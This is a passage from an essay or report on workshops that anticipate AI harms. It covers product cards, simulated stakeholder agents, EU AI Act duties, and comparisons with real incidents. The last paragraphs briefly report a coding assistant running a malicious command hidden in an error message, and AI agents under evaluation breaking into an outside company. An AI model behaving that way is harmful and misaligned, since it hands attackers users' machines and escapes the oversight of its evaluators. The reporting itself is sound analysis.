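A product-card workshop should be much milder, since nobody has to provoke insults about themselves, but some of the study's precautions would still suit it. Participants knew beforehand that the material might offend them, could stop at any time with full pay, and had access to free counselling. Pay needs more thought, because Kim and colleagues argue that it should reflect people's expertise and emotional effort, but their own participants received $38 for a session of two hours or more.

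### How an introduction can steer a group

People need to know something about a system before they can discuss it, and the organisers choose what to tell them. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes two public workshops on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for people. The workshops had eight and six participants, including students, priests, journalists, legal experts and retirees. The researchers first gave participants some background in a short talk on AI, with good and bad examples and possible future effects. Participants then completed stories and built models of imaginary agents from materials such as Lego and Play-Doh.

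Schneiders and colleagues worry that such a talk can push people towards the speakers' own opinions. They ask whether a team with members from a computer science department can be objective, and answer, "No. Of course not." They suggest that researchers stay aware of their biases and try to reduce their influence. This is a modest safeguard, since people often don't notice their biases. It would be more convincing to have a critic of AI and an enthusiast each write an introduction, present them to different groups, and compare the results.

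The AI Failure Cards also steer people, because all seven stories show HAA harming someone and none shows it finding a home for a person whom a busy caseworker had overlooked. This selection is reasonable for collecting remedies for known failures, but it would be a poor basis for asking whether the county should keep HAA, because participants would also need to know how the county would rank people without it.

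### Participation without power

A more serious criticism is that organisers collect what affected people know but leave every decision to the people who were already making it. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, trace this criticism to a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates the verb "participate" and ends with "they profit". They also quote Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Such participation lets those in charge claim that they considered everyone, even when only some benefit.

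Birhane and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, still want more participation. They ask whether participants can influence a project's aims and whether they get a fair return for their contribution. A typical product-card workshop gives participants little influence over the aims, because the organisers have fixed the product and the task before anyone arrives.

Industry practice gives the criticism some support. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector. Documents from 26 of the organisations recommended involving people to rebalance decision-making power. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Only 11 per cent of those surveyed cited giving affected people agency as a reason to involve stakeholders.

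The gap is clearest in who is consulted. In the survey, 28 per cent said their system affected the general public, but only 4 per cent involved the public. For people affected by a system they don't use, the figures were 32 and 11 per cent. Most interviewees said outsiders came in mainly at later stages, when there was already something to show them. By then, a company may make small changes to the interface but is unlikely to reconsider the product.

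The evidence about companies' motives is weaker. Kallina and colleagues treat a wish to understand people's "concerns" as a commercial motive, although a respondent could tick that box because they want to prevent harm. Most respondents came from Prolific, which could not select AI workers directly, so the researchers relied on respondents' own descriptions of their experience.

Nearly half of the interviewees said that getting colleagues to act on what they had learned was a key challenge. One, who had identified significant risks to a vulnerable group, said that management would "do a bit" when there was bad press that could affect the company's numbers.

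Tang and colleagues reply to this kind of criticism by pointing out that representatives of the homeless community approached them about HAA, and that participants wanted to share their experiences but lacked a way to do so. They don't claim that participation solves everything, and they admit that they have little influence over a system that the county designs and runs out of public view. They aim to support what people already do for themselves.

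This is a good answer to the charge that researchers simply took people's knowledge. In one workshop, homeless participants exchanged information about shelters and food, which was useful to them whatever the county did. The answer is weaker when it comes to concerns about power. Independence from the county made it easier for people to speak freely, but it also meant nobody with authority over HAA had to listen. Publishing the workarounds is also risky because a county that learns how workers phrase questions to improve a person's score could tell them to stop.

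### What the AI Act requires

European law gives affected people little say. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout a system's life. They must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

Article 27 applies to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. The rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using certain high-risk systems. Deployers of some credit scoring and insurance systems have the same duty. The wording adopted in 2024 requires deployers to describe who is likely to be affected and how the system could harm them.

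Neither article, as adopted, requires anyone to consult those people. The Act's recitals suggest involving stakeholders, but recitals help courts interpret the law and create no duties themselves. As an example of a general requirement, Kallina and colleagues quote a passage that promotes "stakeholders' participation", but it comes from the chapter on voluntary codes of conduct.

The duties in Articles 9 and 27 do not apply yet either. A 2026 amendment to the Act postponed most obligations for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A European city with a tool like HAA would probably fall under the earlier date. It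 could then comply with Article 27 by having an official write about people like Charlie without meeting any of them.

### Whether anyone acted on the results

Tang and colleagues report no change to HAA resulting from their workshops. Schneiders and colleagues took the public's 14 imaginary agents to a third workshop, where 43 people from government, industry and other organisations discussed whether the agents were feasible and when they might exist. This was a step towards using the results, but the people who had made the models were not there to explain them or hear the discussion. The researchers now think involving the same people throughout would be better.

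Birhane and colleagues argue that the benefits of participation, such as a sense of empowerment, are often gradual and hard to measure, so a simple cost-benefit comparison can make participation look like a waste of money. Empowerment may be hard to measure, but anyone can check whether a county has started counting visits from street medical teams. Before a workshop, organisers could ask whoever runs the system to promise a written answer to each proposal within six months. If they refused, participants would at least know that the workshop was likely to achieve little.

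Participants have shaped the outcome in some documented cases, although they were building technology instead of listing its harms. Birhane and colleagues describe Masakhane, a community of more than 400 people who work on machine translation for African languages. Its members voted on meeting agendas, supplied and checked the data, and helped build the models. In New Zealand, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, and then refused to let companies have the recordings.

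The Māori speakers could refuse because they had something that companies wanted. Better cards won't give housing applicants the same leverage, because applicants need the county far more than it needs their opinion of HAA.

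## Starting groups from a list of risks: the 2026 seeding experiment

The stories on the AI Failure Cards came from people whom a real system had harmed. Invented products have no such victims, so organisers who want to give a group starting material have to find it elsewhere. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues compared a list of risks that AI practitioners had written in earlier workshops, mainly the Salieri ones, with a list from language-model agents playing stakeholders. Teams of young chatbot users received one of the lists and then made a Futures Wheel about a chatbot companion.

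The researchers wanted to supply a list because groups that start from nothing tend to concentrate on familiar risks, such as privacy, before they reach less obvious ones. Earlier tools had also used language models to suggest risks. *AHA! Facilitating AI Impact Assessment by Generating Examples of Harms* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) generated harms for different stakeholders. Farsight (2024) helped people who write prompts for AI applications explore possible harms, and *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) generated uses as well as risks. Zhou and colleagues object that such tools treat the model as a single expert, which tends to produce plausible but generic risks.

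### How the agents make their list

The process can start from only five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, end user and regulator. A language model plays each role and names other people whom the product affects or who have influence over it. Those people also become agents and name others, until nobody new appears or the process reaches a set limit. The program merges roles that mean nearly the same thing. For the chatbot companion, the network grew to include a parent, a policy maker and a clinical pharmacist.

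The program links two roles if one has named the other. It then drops weak links and removes loops so that risks travel in only one direction. In each round, an agent reads the risks that its immediate predecessors wrote in the previous round and writes its own. The pharmacist therefore sees only what a few neighbours pass on.

The researchers tried three arrangements of links: a hierarchy, a random network and a "small-world" network, in which closely related roles form dense clusters with a few long links between them. Finally, they ranked the risks by the network position of the agents who had raised them, once using degree centrality, which counts an agent's links, and once using betweenness centrality.

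### Betweenness centrality in a small network

Betweenness centrality measures how often someone lies on the shortest path between two other people. Suppose seven stakeholders in Larder, the kitchen camera, pass risks along a chain. The engineer and the designer pass theirs to the product manager, who passes them to the home help. She passes them to the son, who passes them to the owner and a neighbour.

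Three people come before the home help and three come after her. Every path from the first three to the last three goes through her, so her betweenness is 3 × 3 = 9. The product manager has two people before him and four after, and the son has four before and two after, so each has a betweenness of 8. Degree centrality would rank the home help below both of them because she has only two links and they have three each.

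The betweenness of a person *v* is the sum of σₛₜ(*v*)/σₛₜ over all pairs of other people *s* and *t*, where σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from *s* to *t* and σₛₜ(*v*) is the number of those paths that pass through *v*.

A risk's score is the sum of the scores of everyone who mentioned it. If only the home help mentions that the camera may count her sandwich as the owner's lunch, that risk scores 9. A data breach that both the manager and the son mention scores 16, so risks that more people mention still have an advantage.

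The owner scores zero because nobody comes after him, and in a one-way network a person at the beginning or end of every path is never between two others. If only the owner points out that he fasts during Ramadan, the risk he raises goes to the bottom of the list, even though it is his kitchen. Zhou and colleagues argue that people who connect separate groups notice risks that others miss. This is plausible, but the people most affected by a product may not connect anybody.

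### What the novelty scores leave out

Before testing the lists on people, Zhou and colleagues compared versions of their method with one another and with simpler uses of language models. The scores below are out of 5. The combined score covers plausibility, likelihood, uniqueness, usability and severity.

| How the language models worked | Novelty | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| One model answering as an expert | 2.32 | 3.29 |
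| Several agents, no network | 2.98 | 3.72 |
| Small-world network, five fixed roles, betweenness | 2.36 | 3.19 |
| Random network, expanded roles, betweenness | 3.22 | 3.78 |
| Small-world network, expanded roles, degree | 3.18 | 4.05 |
| Small-world network, expanded roles, betweenness | 3.48 | 3.99 |

Adding roles made the biggest difference to novelty, although Zhou and colleagues emphasise the network. With five fixed roles, the small-world network's output was hardly more novel than a single model's. Letting the agents name more stakeholders raised novelty by 1.12 points, whereas switching from a random to a small-world network, or from degree to betweenness, added about 0.3. An organiser without the software could probably get much of the benefit by asking a model who else the product affects, then asking it for risks from each one's perspective.

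The novelty scores have a more serious problem, because they leave out the ideas that would best show what agents can add. The researchers scored only those of the agents' risks that matched one of the 244 risks from the practitioners' workshops, so an idea that no practitioner had written received no score, however original it was.

The parent agent generated one of the risks that received the top novelty score of 5, which was that people would rely too much on the chatbot and neglect real relationships. But the practitioners' list already included social alienation from overreliance, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research describes this harm.

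Only 108 of the practitioners' 244 risks, or 44 per cent, matched any that the language-model agents had produced. The researchers may have overlooked some matches because they checked only the five closest candidates for each risk, but a company that relied on the agents alone would probably have missed many of the practitioners' ideas.

### Forty chatbot users and two lists

The test with people involved 40 young, regular chatbot users in 11 teams of three or four. Most came from non-Western backgrounds: 15 described themselves as Middle Eastern or North African, ten as Asian, eight as White and four as Black. Zhou and colleagues recruited them because risk assessments rarely include people like them. Half used chatbots several times a day. Thirteen had experienced harm from technology, such as surveillance, misinformation or social media addiction. The participants were probably close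 to laypeople, but Zhou and colleagues do not report their education or knowledge of AI.

The researchers randomly assigned five teams to the practitioners' list and six to the agents' list. Each list came in its own short impact assessment report about the same fictional company. The reports printed in the appendix contain 20 risks each. The teams then worked through the three rings of the Wheel.

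| Average number of risks per team | Practitioners' list | Agents' list |
|---|---|---|
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| All rings | 15.6 | 21.1 |
| *By category* | | |
| Human-computer interaction | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| AI system failures and limitations | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Privacy and security | 1.5 | 1.0 |

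Teams with the agents' list wrote 35 per cent more risks than the other teams, and the extra risks were all in the outer rings. The other teams averaged 5.2 risks in every ring, which suggests they may have written one consequence for each note and moved on. If so, the agents' list led teams to ask "what happens next?" more than once about the same note.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the agents' list was significantly more effective, but they report no statistical test of the difference, even in the appendix, and no totals for individual teams. With five teams against six, a gap of 5.5 risks would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if the standard deviation of the team totals was below about 4. A couple of unusually talkative teams could push the standard deviation above 4.

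Team size could also explain some of the gap. Splitting 40 people into 11 teams of three or four gives seven teams of four and four of three, but Zhou and colleagues don't say which teams got which list. If all six teams with the agents' list had four members, they wrote about 5.3 risks per person, compared with 4.9 in the other teams. If the larger teams mostly had the practitioners' list, the advantage of the agents' list was bigger than it looks.

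### Did the teams repeat what they had read?

The kinds of risks the teams wrote about partly follow the lists. The practitioners' list includes data breaches and the chatbot revealing other people's cases, while the agents' printed list has nothing on privacy. Teams with the practitioners' list wrote more privacy risks. Half of the agents' 20 risks are about technical performance, such as missing signs of a crisis or crashing under heavy use, and only teams with that list wrote about system failures.

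Zhou and colleagues' averages don't fit their claim that privacy was the only category in which the practitioners' list led. Outside the four categories in the table, teams averaged 5.7 risks with the practitioners' list and 2.8 with the agents' list. Unless many risks went unclassified, teams with the practitioners' list must also have led in at least one of the taxonomy's three remaining categories: discrimination, misinformation and malicious use. Their list included biased answers, false information and scams, so such a lead would be another sign that people stay close to what they have read.

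The socioeconomic risks are harder to explain as copying. The practitioners' list had more entries about laws and markets, but teams with the agents' list wrote more than twice as many socioeconomic risks.

The wording of the lists may have contributed to the difference. The practitioners' list includes the vague "Possibilities of scams" and an entry that begins with the word "anthropomorphization". The agents' list is in plain sentences, many of which already contain a cause and an effect, such as "Users could misunderstand medication advice and take medicine incorrectly." It is much easier to say what happens after somebody takes medicine incorrectly than what follows from "Possibilities of scams". Rewriting the practitioners' risks in the same style might have removed much of the difference, and this would be easy to test.

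Every team also started with a list, so the agents' list may have helped, the practitioners' list may have held teams back, or both. The second explanation is quite possible because of fixation. A team that has just read 20 familiar risks might feel that there are few left to find.

Zhou and colleagues also didn't have anyone rate the teams' 204 risks for plausibility, severity or novelty. This matters because all the additional risks were in the outer rings, where raters in the Salieri study found risks less plausible. The experiment gives organisers a reason to try a list like this, but it doesn't show that the teams using one produced better assessments.

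### Agents for breadth, experts for judgement

Fröhling and colleagues, who include Bogucka and Quercia, come closer to comparing the quality of the risks that agents and people identify. They gave six agents different attitudes to AI, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic", because in a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90 per cent of the third-round results were risks rather than benefits. The agents worked through a Futures Wheel separately, and the researchers then removed duplicates.

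The experiment had 30 runs for each of four products: a chatbot companion, a talking toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that matches people seeking assisted death with providers. On average, a run produced 86 to 110 consequences, depending on the product, and these covered 27 to 47 different risks. Without AI help, domain experts identified 7 to 17 risks per product and lay people identified 14 to 20. With AI help, experts identified 23 to 32 and lay people 13 to 23.

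The agents therefore produced longer lists, but not necessarily broader ones. They wrote almost nothing about the environment. New risks and benefits became rare after about 20 runs, so agents also reach saturation. Many of their risks were enormous and rather vague, such as a soft toy causing trust in educational institutions to collapse. This may be partly because the agents were told to look for systemic consequences and describe them as certainties.

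A panel of 170 experts rated the risks identified by agents, and a separate panel of 120 rated those identified by people. The people's risks scored lower for novelty but higher for likelihood and severity. The two panels may have used the rating scales differently, so it would have been better to give each panel a mixture of both kinds of risk. Fröhling and colleagues did give such a mixture to seven senior specialists, whom they call domain leaders, without telling them where each risk came from.

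These leaders considered about 75 per cent of the agents' risks systemic, compared with 93 per cent for the larger panel. The leaders rejected some risks because they had little to do with the product. One pointed out that data breaches "happen all the time" with any AI. Others doubted that a griefbot could make social cohesion collapse.

The leaders also added 19 risks of their own. One leader imagined a child telling the toy that someone was hurting them and asked, "Will it ever reach the school or the police?" A developer can act on this immediately by deciding what the toy should say and whom it should alert. The agents had predicted weaker social skills and lifelong profiling, but a developer working only from a list of such trends could easily overlook that child's need for help.

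This is good evidence that specialists add something, but weaker evidence that their judgement is reliable. Of two leaders who assessed the assisted-death app, one considered 58 per cent of its risks systemic and the other 92 per cent. Either they used the word very differently, or at least one of them was wrong about many of the risks. A company that asks an expert to cut down the agents' list could end up with a very different result depending on which expert it asks.

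### When to hand out the list

Zhou and colleagues gave out their lists before the teams had written anything. Participants in the Salieri and ArcLight workshops would probably have objected, because they liked to finish their own ideas first. One participant told Govers and colleagues that AI suggestions could influence the group and that without them "maybe we would come with different ideas". The facilitators in the Global AI Dialogues introduced their risk impulse cards only when ideas were running out.

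Letting a team finish the first ring on its own before handing out the agents' list seems the better default. Teams with either list wrote the same number of first-ring risks, so there is no sign that the agents' list helped at that stage. The difference appeared in the second ring. Waiting would also give organisers a record of what people thought of by themselves.

None of these studies compared an early list with a late one. In a useful experiment, some teams would get the list at the start, some after the first ring and some not at all, and researchers would mark every risk that repeats an item on the list. The experiment would need far more than 11 teams.

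### Preparing for participation or replacing it

Simulated stakeholders are controversial even when they produce useful ideas. *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, a 2024 study of language models as interview participants, describes a "surrogate effect", in which simulations displace, and often distort, the voices of the communities they are meant to represent. *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024) similarly argues that replacing research participants with AI undermines representation and inclusion, but it does not rule out AI that supports people's participation.

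Zhou and colleagues largely accept these objections. They warn that simulated stakeholders can become caricatures, and that organisations must not give auditors or regulators the results in place of evidence from real people. They also suggest that the tool could increase participation. If the simulation shows that a mental health advocate is important for finding severe risks, organisers can use this to justify the cost of recruiting one.

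This agrees with *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024), which argues that simulations can complement participants but cannot replace them. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) is more optimistic and argues that only rigorous testing can establish how well simulations work, because theoretical objections can only partly settle the question.

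Researchers could settle part of the dispute by asking 50 parents about a chatbot companion and checking how many of their worries a simulated parent had raised. But even if it had raised all of them, the objection that parents should have a say in a product that affects their children would remain.

Whether a simulation counts as preparation also depends on what it prepares. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes using simulated participants to find survey questions that people might misinterpret, before real people answer the survey. The simulation improves the questions, but people still supply the answers. A list of risks also supplies possible answers, so it can influence what people say much more, even when everyone involved wants them to participate.

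The greater danger may be that organisations short of money stop after the simulation. Zhou and colleagues themselves say that assembling representative groups is often infeasible, and a manager who agrees could easily decide not to invite affected people at all. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Fröhling and colleagues studied whether organisations that use such tools go on to invite more affected people or fewer.

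## How anticipated harms compare with harms that have occurred

Zhou and colleagues counted the risks each team wrote, and Govers and colleagues had people rate theirs for plausibility. Neither method shows whether the groups were right, which would require comparing a list with what happened later. A listed harm that occurred would be a hit, a harm that occurred but nobody had listed would be a miss, and a listed harm that never occurred would be a false alarm. The share of actual harms that the group anticipated would be hits ÷ (hits + misses).

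This calculation needs a complete record of harms, which nobody has. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the main attempts to keep one. The AI Incident Database has collected more than 1,600 reports from news, industry and academic sources. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses language models to search international news and has catalogued more than 17,000 incidents. The second count is about ten times the first, which suggests that the total depends on who is counting and how.

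Harms can also take years to become public. A 13-year-old girl in Colorado died in November 2023 after confiding in a character on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and her parents sued in September 2025. Anyone who checked a list of risks against court records in the summer of 2025 would not have found her case.

False alarms are even harder to identify, because workshop lists don't include dates by which the harms are expected to occur. A harm that hasn't happened by 2026 may still happen in 2030.

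No published study seems to have checked whether the predictions from a product-card workshop came true. Zhou and colleagues compared the risks that the language-model agents predicted with those that the practitioners predicted, but that only shows whether the two sets of predictions agree. Rowe and colleagues collected people's worries about AI along with their experiences, but leave to future work whether the worries are early signs of harm.

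A first test would be fairly easy to run. The 244 Salieri risks date from June and July 2025, and Rowe and colleagues' collection of Reddit posts runs until June 2026. Raters could look for posts that match each risk in a list that mixes the Salieri risks with risks written for an unrelated product. If the unrelated risks matched almost as often, the matches would provide very little evidence that the Salieri risks were accurate predictions.

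### Companion chatbots

Nobody has built Salieri, so any comparison has to use harms from similar products. It also has to rely on the 20 risks from practitioners and 20 from agents that Zhou and colleagues printed. They drew both sets at random from the highest-ranked risks, so a harm missing from the printed 20 may be among the other 224.

The best-known lawsuit is Megan Garcia's. Her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and she sued the company that October. Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so the families' claims never went to trial.

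| What happened | Closest practitioners' risk | Closest agents' risk |
|---|---|---|
| Families sued over the deaths of minors | Physical or mental health harms | Missing signs of danger or crisis |
| Users grieved when a company changed or withdrew a model | Users may feel harmed if the chatbot changes | None |
| A bankrupt company put users' chats up for sale | Hacks or data breaches | None |

"Physical or mental health harms to individuals or their relationships" is broad enough to cover a headache as well as the deaths. Counting it as a correct prediction is generous, because a developer could not have used it to decide what to build. The agents' risk is much better, since it leads directly to testing how the chatbot responds to someone in danger.

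The practitioners' full list probably included a risk similar to the agents' warning about failing to identify a crisis, because raters scored only the agents' risks that matched one of the practitioners'. They gave this warning 4 out of 5 for novelty, which is odd given that Garcia's lawsuit had been in the news since 2024.

Neither printed list mentions children. This is a more serious gap, because a company worried about children may bar them from its product, and not just improve its crisis messages as it would if it were worried about crises in general. Character.AI introduced restrictions for users under 18 in October 2025. The youngest workshop participant was 22, and the description of Salieri that Govers and colleagues quote doesn't give the users' ages.

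The practitioners' clearest success was the prediction "Users may feel harmed if the chatbot changes." In August 2025, within weeks of the last workshop, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, a model that many people had grown attached to. It brought GPT-4o back after complaints and retired it permanently in February 2026. Rowe and colleagues found 8,477 posts about this kind of loss, with peaks in both months. One person wrote, "My grief lives in a little corner of my heart." The researchers found no direct equivalent of this harm in any of the expert lists of AI harms they reviewed.

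But participants may have been remembering harms instead of predicting them. Replika, another companion service, had upset many users in February 2023 by removing erotic role-play. According to Zhou and colleagues, all 45 participants used companion chatbots. The participants met eight months after Garcia sued, so even a specific warning about suicide would have shown little foresight.

The dispute over the sale of Character.AI's user chats is the clearest example of a problem the workshops failed to anticipate. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes the objections that followed. In December, the company wrote in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section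 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had won the platform and would also receive its user data, except data from people under 18. The sale still needed court approval.

Both of the practitioners' printed privacy risks involve software failures. But a bankruptcy sale can transfer someone's most private conversations to a stranger even when the software works as intended. Participants were playing employees of an existing company, so they had little reason to imagine it failing. If someone had, they could easily have proposed a promise in the terms of service to delete all chats if the company fails.

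Some harms on the practitioners' list, such as "increased loneliness", cannot be checked against events because they don't lead to lawsuits or happen on a particular date. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among 981 people followed for four weeks, those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this does not settle whether the practitioners were right.

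### Kidneys and livers

We cannot compare anticipated and actual harms for ArcLight, the kidney-allocation system, because Govers and colleagues do not individually print any of the 88 risks that groups in the main study listed. The history of organ allocation does show what a group would have had to notice to anticipate actual harms.

In the United States, adults can start building up waiting time for a kidney once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. One widely used formula, published in 2009, multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. A Black patient whose estimate was 17.5 before this adjustment scored 20.3 and could not start building up time until their kidneys got worse, while a white patient with the same results could start immediately.

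The American transplant network banned such formulas in 2022 and then told hospitals to correct the waiting times of patients already on the list. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 Black patients had received credit for additional waiting time, two years on average.

Whether a group anticipated a harm depends on how much detail the rater demands. Suppose an ArcLight group had written "The system may be biased against Black patients." Most raters would count that as anticipating the harm. But engineers could test ArcLight's ranking for months without finding the problem if the biased number came from a laboratory and they took it as a fact about the patient. To prevent the harm, someone in the group would have had to know that the formula for that number included race.

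Britain's Transplant Benefit Score helps decide who is offered a liver. Since 2018 it has ranked patients by how much longer they are likely to live with a transplant than without one, but it counts only the first five years. A 25-year-old who would gain forty years gets no more credit than someone who would gain five. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that this puts younger patients at a disadvantage. The five-year limit has a large effect, but it is a technical detail that a product card of a few sentences would almost certainly leave out.

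### What people report on Reddit

Lawsuits and scandals cover only harms serious enough to interest a lawyer or a journalist. Rowe and colleagues looked for more ordinary harms in 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, identified about 575,000 posts about harm from AI. It then developed 12 categories and 47 subcategories from the posts, without starting from an expert list.

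The table compares some of the subcategories with the two printed lists.

| Harm on Reddit | Posts | Practitioners' list | Agents' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor annoyances | 99,458 | No | No |
| Anxiety about AI and the future | 40,959 | No | Partly |
| Exposure of personal information | 36,045 | Yes | No |
| Invented or false facts | 28,238 | Yes | Partly |
| No human to appeal to | 22,796 | No | No |
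| Forgotten conversations | 20,950 | No | No |
| Wrongful account bans | 19,690 | No | No |
| Addiction and dependence | 19,100 | Yes | Yes |
| Grief over a lost companion | 8,477 | Yes | No |
| Mental health crises and self-harm | 5,393 | In general terms | Yes |

Both lists cover fairly well what a chatbot might do to someone's mind, but they cover poorly how a company treats its customers. For example, a mistaken ban can take away a companion that someone has talked to every night for a year, and with no human to appeal to, they may never get it back. A group of Salieri employees could have fixed the problem of mistaken bans without appeal more easily than loneliness.

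The counts cover all kinds of AI, from delivery apps to coding tools, so they don't measure how common each harm is among users of companion chatbots. They are also a poor guide to severity. Annoyances have the highest counts because they are common and people like complaining about them, while people who have died can't report what happened to them. Reddit's users tend to be young, male, American and well educated, so the counts would probably also miss the owner of a kitchen camera like Larder.

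The classification also contains errors. In a check of 100 posts, 35 of the 50 that the model had accepted were about harm from AI, as was one of the 50 it had rejected. Rowe and colleagues conclude that the model caught 97 per cent of the relevant posts. That is true of the sample, but only half the sample was rejected posts, while the model rejected about nine posts for every one it accepted overall. If one in 50 of all 5.2 million rejected posts was relevant, the model missed about 100,000 and caught closer to 80 per cent. This estimate depends on a single post, but it suggests that 97 per cent is too high.

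Rowe and colleagues also compared their classification with the 24 risks in the AI Risk Repository, an expert list from MIT. Their classification fully covered 13 risks and partly covered eight. It missed environmental harm, the concentration of power, and the welfare of AI systems. People seldom post about harms they cannot trace to a particular product, even when they are affected. Checking a workshop's list only against Reddit will therefore make such harms look like false alarms.

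### What specialists rank highest

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about the same 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. In three rounds, experts rated how severe each risk in their own field would be over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

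If governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks, which all scored 3.49. Concentration of power scored 3.47 and false information 3.44, gaps so small that the order means little. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

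Only false information has a clear counterpart on the practitioners' Salieri list. The concentration of power is loosely matched by the worry that new companies may find it harder to get started. Weapons and races between developers don't appear on either printed list, which is reasonable for a companion chatbot. But a company could hold a workshop for every product it makes and never discuss its race with other developers, because the race doesn't belong to any one product.

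Overreliance, which both Salieri lists include, came 20th for severity but eighth when Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose their three greatest concerns. Only those with relevant expertise had rated severity, which may explain part of the gap. The severity scale may explain more of it, because it classes one to 99 casualties as "substantial", below "severe" and "catastrophic", so the deaths behind the chatbot lawsuits would not rank very high. That scale suits a government comparing many threats, but a company that makes one chatbot should use one that puts a single death at the top.

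The survey is also a set of predictions that nobody can check until 2030, so it can show where workshops and specialists disagree, but not which of them is right.

Its findings about responsibility are more directly useful to organisers. The experts said that users and other affected people were the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and that developers of general-purpose AI and governments were the most responsible for reducing them. The Salieri workshops had stand-ins for the developers but left out users and other affected people, who are the most likely to know what the harm would be like.

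### Why nobody notices what is missing

Groups usually have much more trouble judging how much they have left out than noticing that they have run out of ideas. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed this in *Fault Trees* with a diagram of reasons a car might not start. The full version had six main branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated the share of failures that belonged to each branch.

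Other people saw the diagram with three of its six main branches removed. The missing causes belonged under "all other problems", so the share these people assigned to that category should have been higher by the amount that people with the full diagram had assigned to the three missing branches.

| Branches removed | "All other problems" with the full diagram | What it should have become | What people estimated |
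|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |

When a diagram of why cars won't start left out causes such as the battery, people still put less than a quarter of failures under "other". Experienced mechanics also failed to allow for the omissions. Asking people to think about what the diagram had left out helped only partly.

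A wall of sticky notes could easily have the same effect. Thirty risks sorted into groups look like a complete assessment, and nothing on the wall shows that one is missing. The experiments differ from a workshop in an important way, because participants received a finished diagram instead of making one. People who have struggled to think of thirty risks may be more aware that there are others, or they may be too satisfied with their list to consider what is missing.

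Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a problem into two branches made it seem more important. If one group writes a single note about privacy and another writes separate notes about hackers, leaks and tracking, the second group may give privacy more attention only because it has more notes on the wall.

The 47 Reddit subcategories would make a good end-of-session checklist because they include bans and billing as well as despair. A group could go through them in ten minutes.

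### What a product card leaves out

Groups may miss some harms because the card gives the product a purpose, and people may use it for something else. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to their lawsuit, he began by using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about wanting to die. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Given a card for a homework helper, most groups would think of cheating and wrong answers. Organisers could address this by first asking what else people might use the product for.

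A card also makes it natural to imagine one user at a time. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, many people lost the same companion at once, and those most likely to understand were grieving too, whereas someone whose friend moves abroad can turn to other friends for help. The Futures Wheel partly corrects for this focus on single users by assuming that the product is already mainstream, and Zhou and colleagues' seeded teams identified more of these second- and third-order risks. Empathy Mapping uses two imagined people, which gives a group much less reason to think about how many people a harm would affect.

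Harms can also come from two products that are harmless separately. Suppose Larder alerts its owner's son when she stops eating, and an assistant on his phone hides notifications he usually ignores. After a month of false alarms, the assistant hides a real alert. Neither company's workshop would be likely to anticipate this, because each group's card describes only one of the products. Rowe and colleagues report a real case in which a coding assistant read an error message containing a hidden malicious command, ran the command to fix the error, and gave a hacker access to the user's computer.

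Finally, a product card describes something that customers will use, so it leaves out harm that a system causes while its developers are building or testing it. In July 2026, according to the independent evaluator METR, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into an outside company. To anticipate this, a group would have needed a card that described the test: what the agents were trying to achieve, which computers they could reach, and who would notice if they got out.
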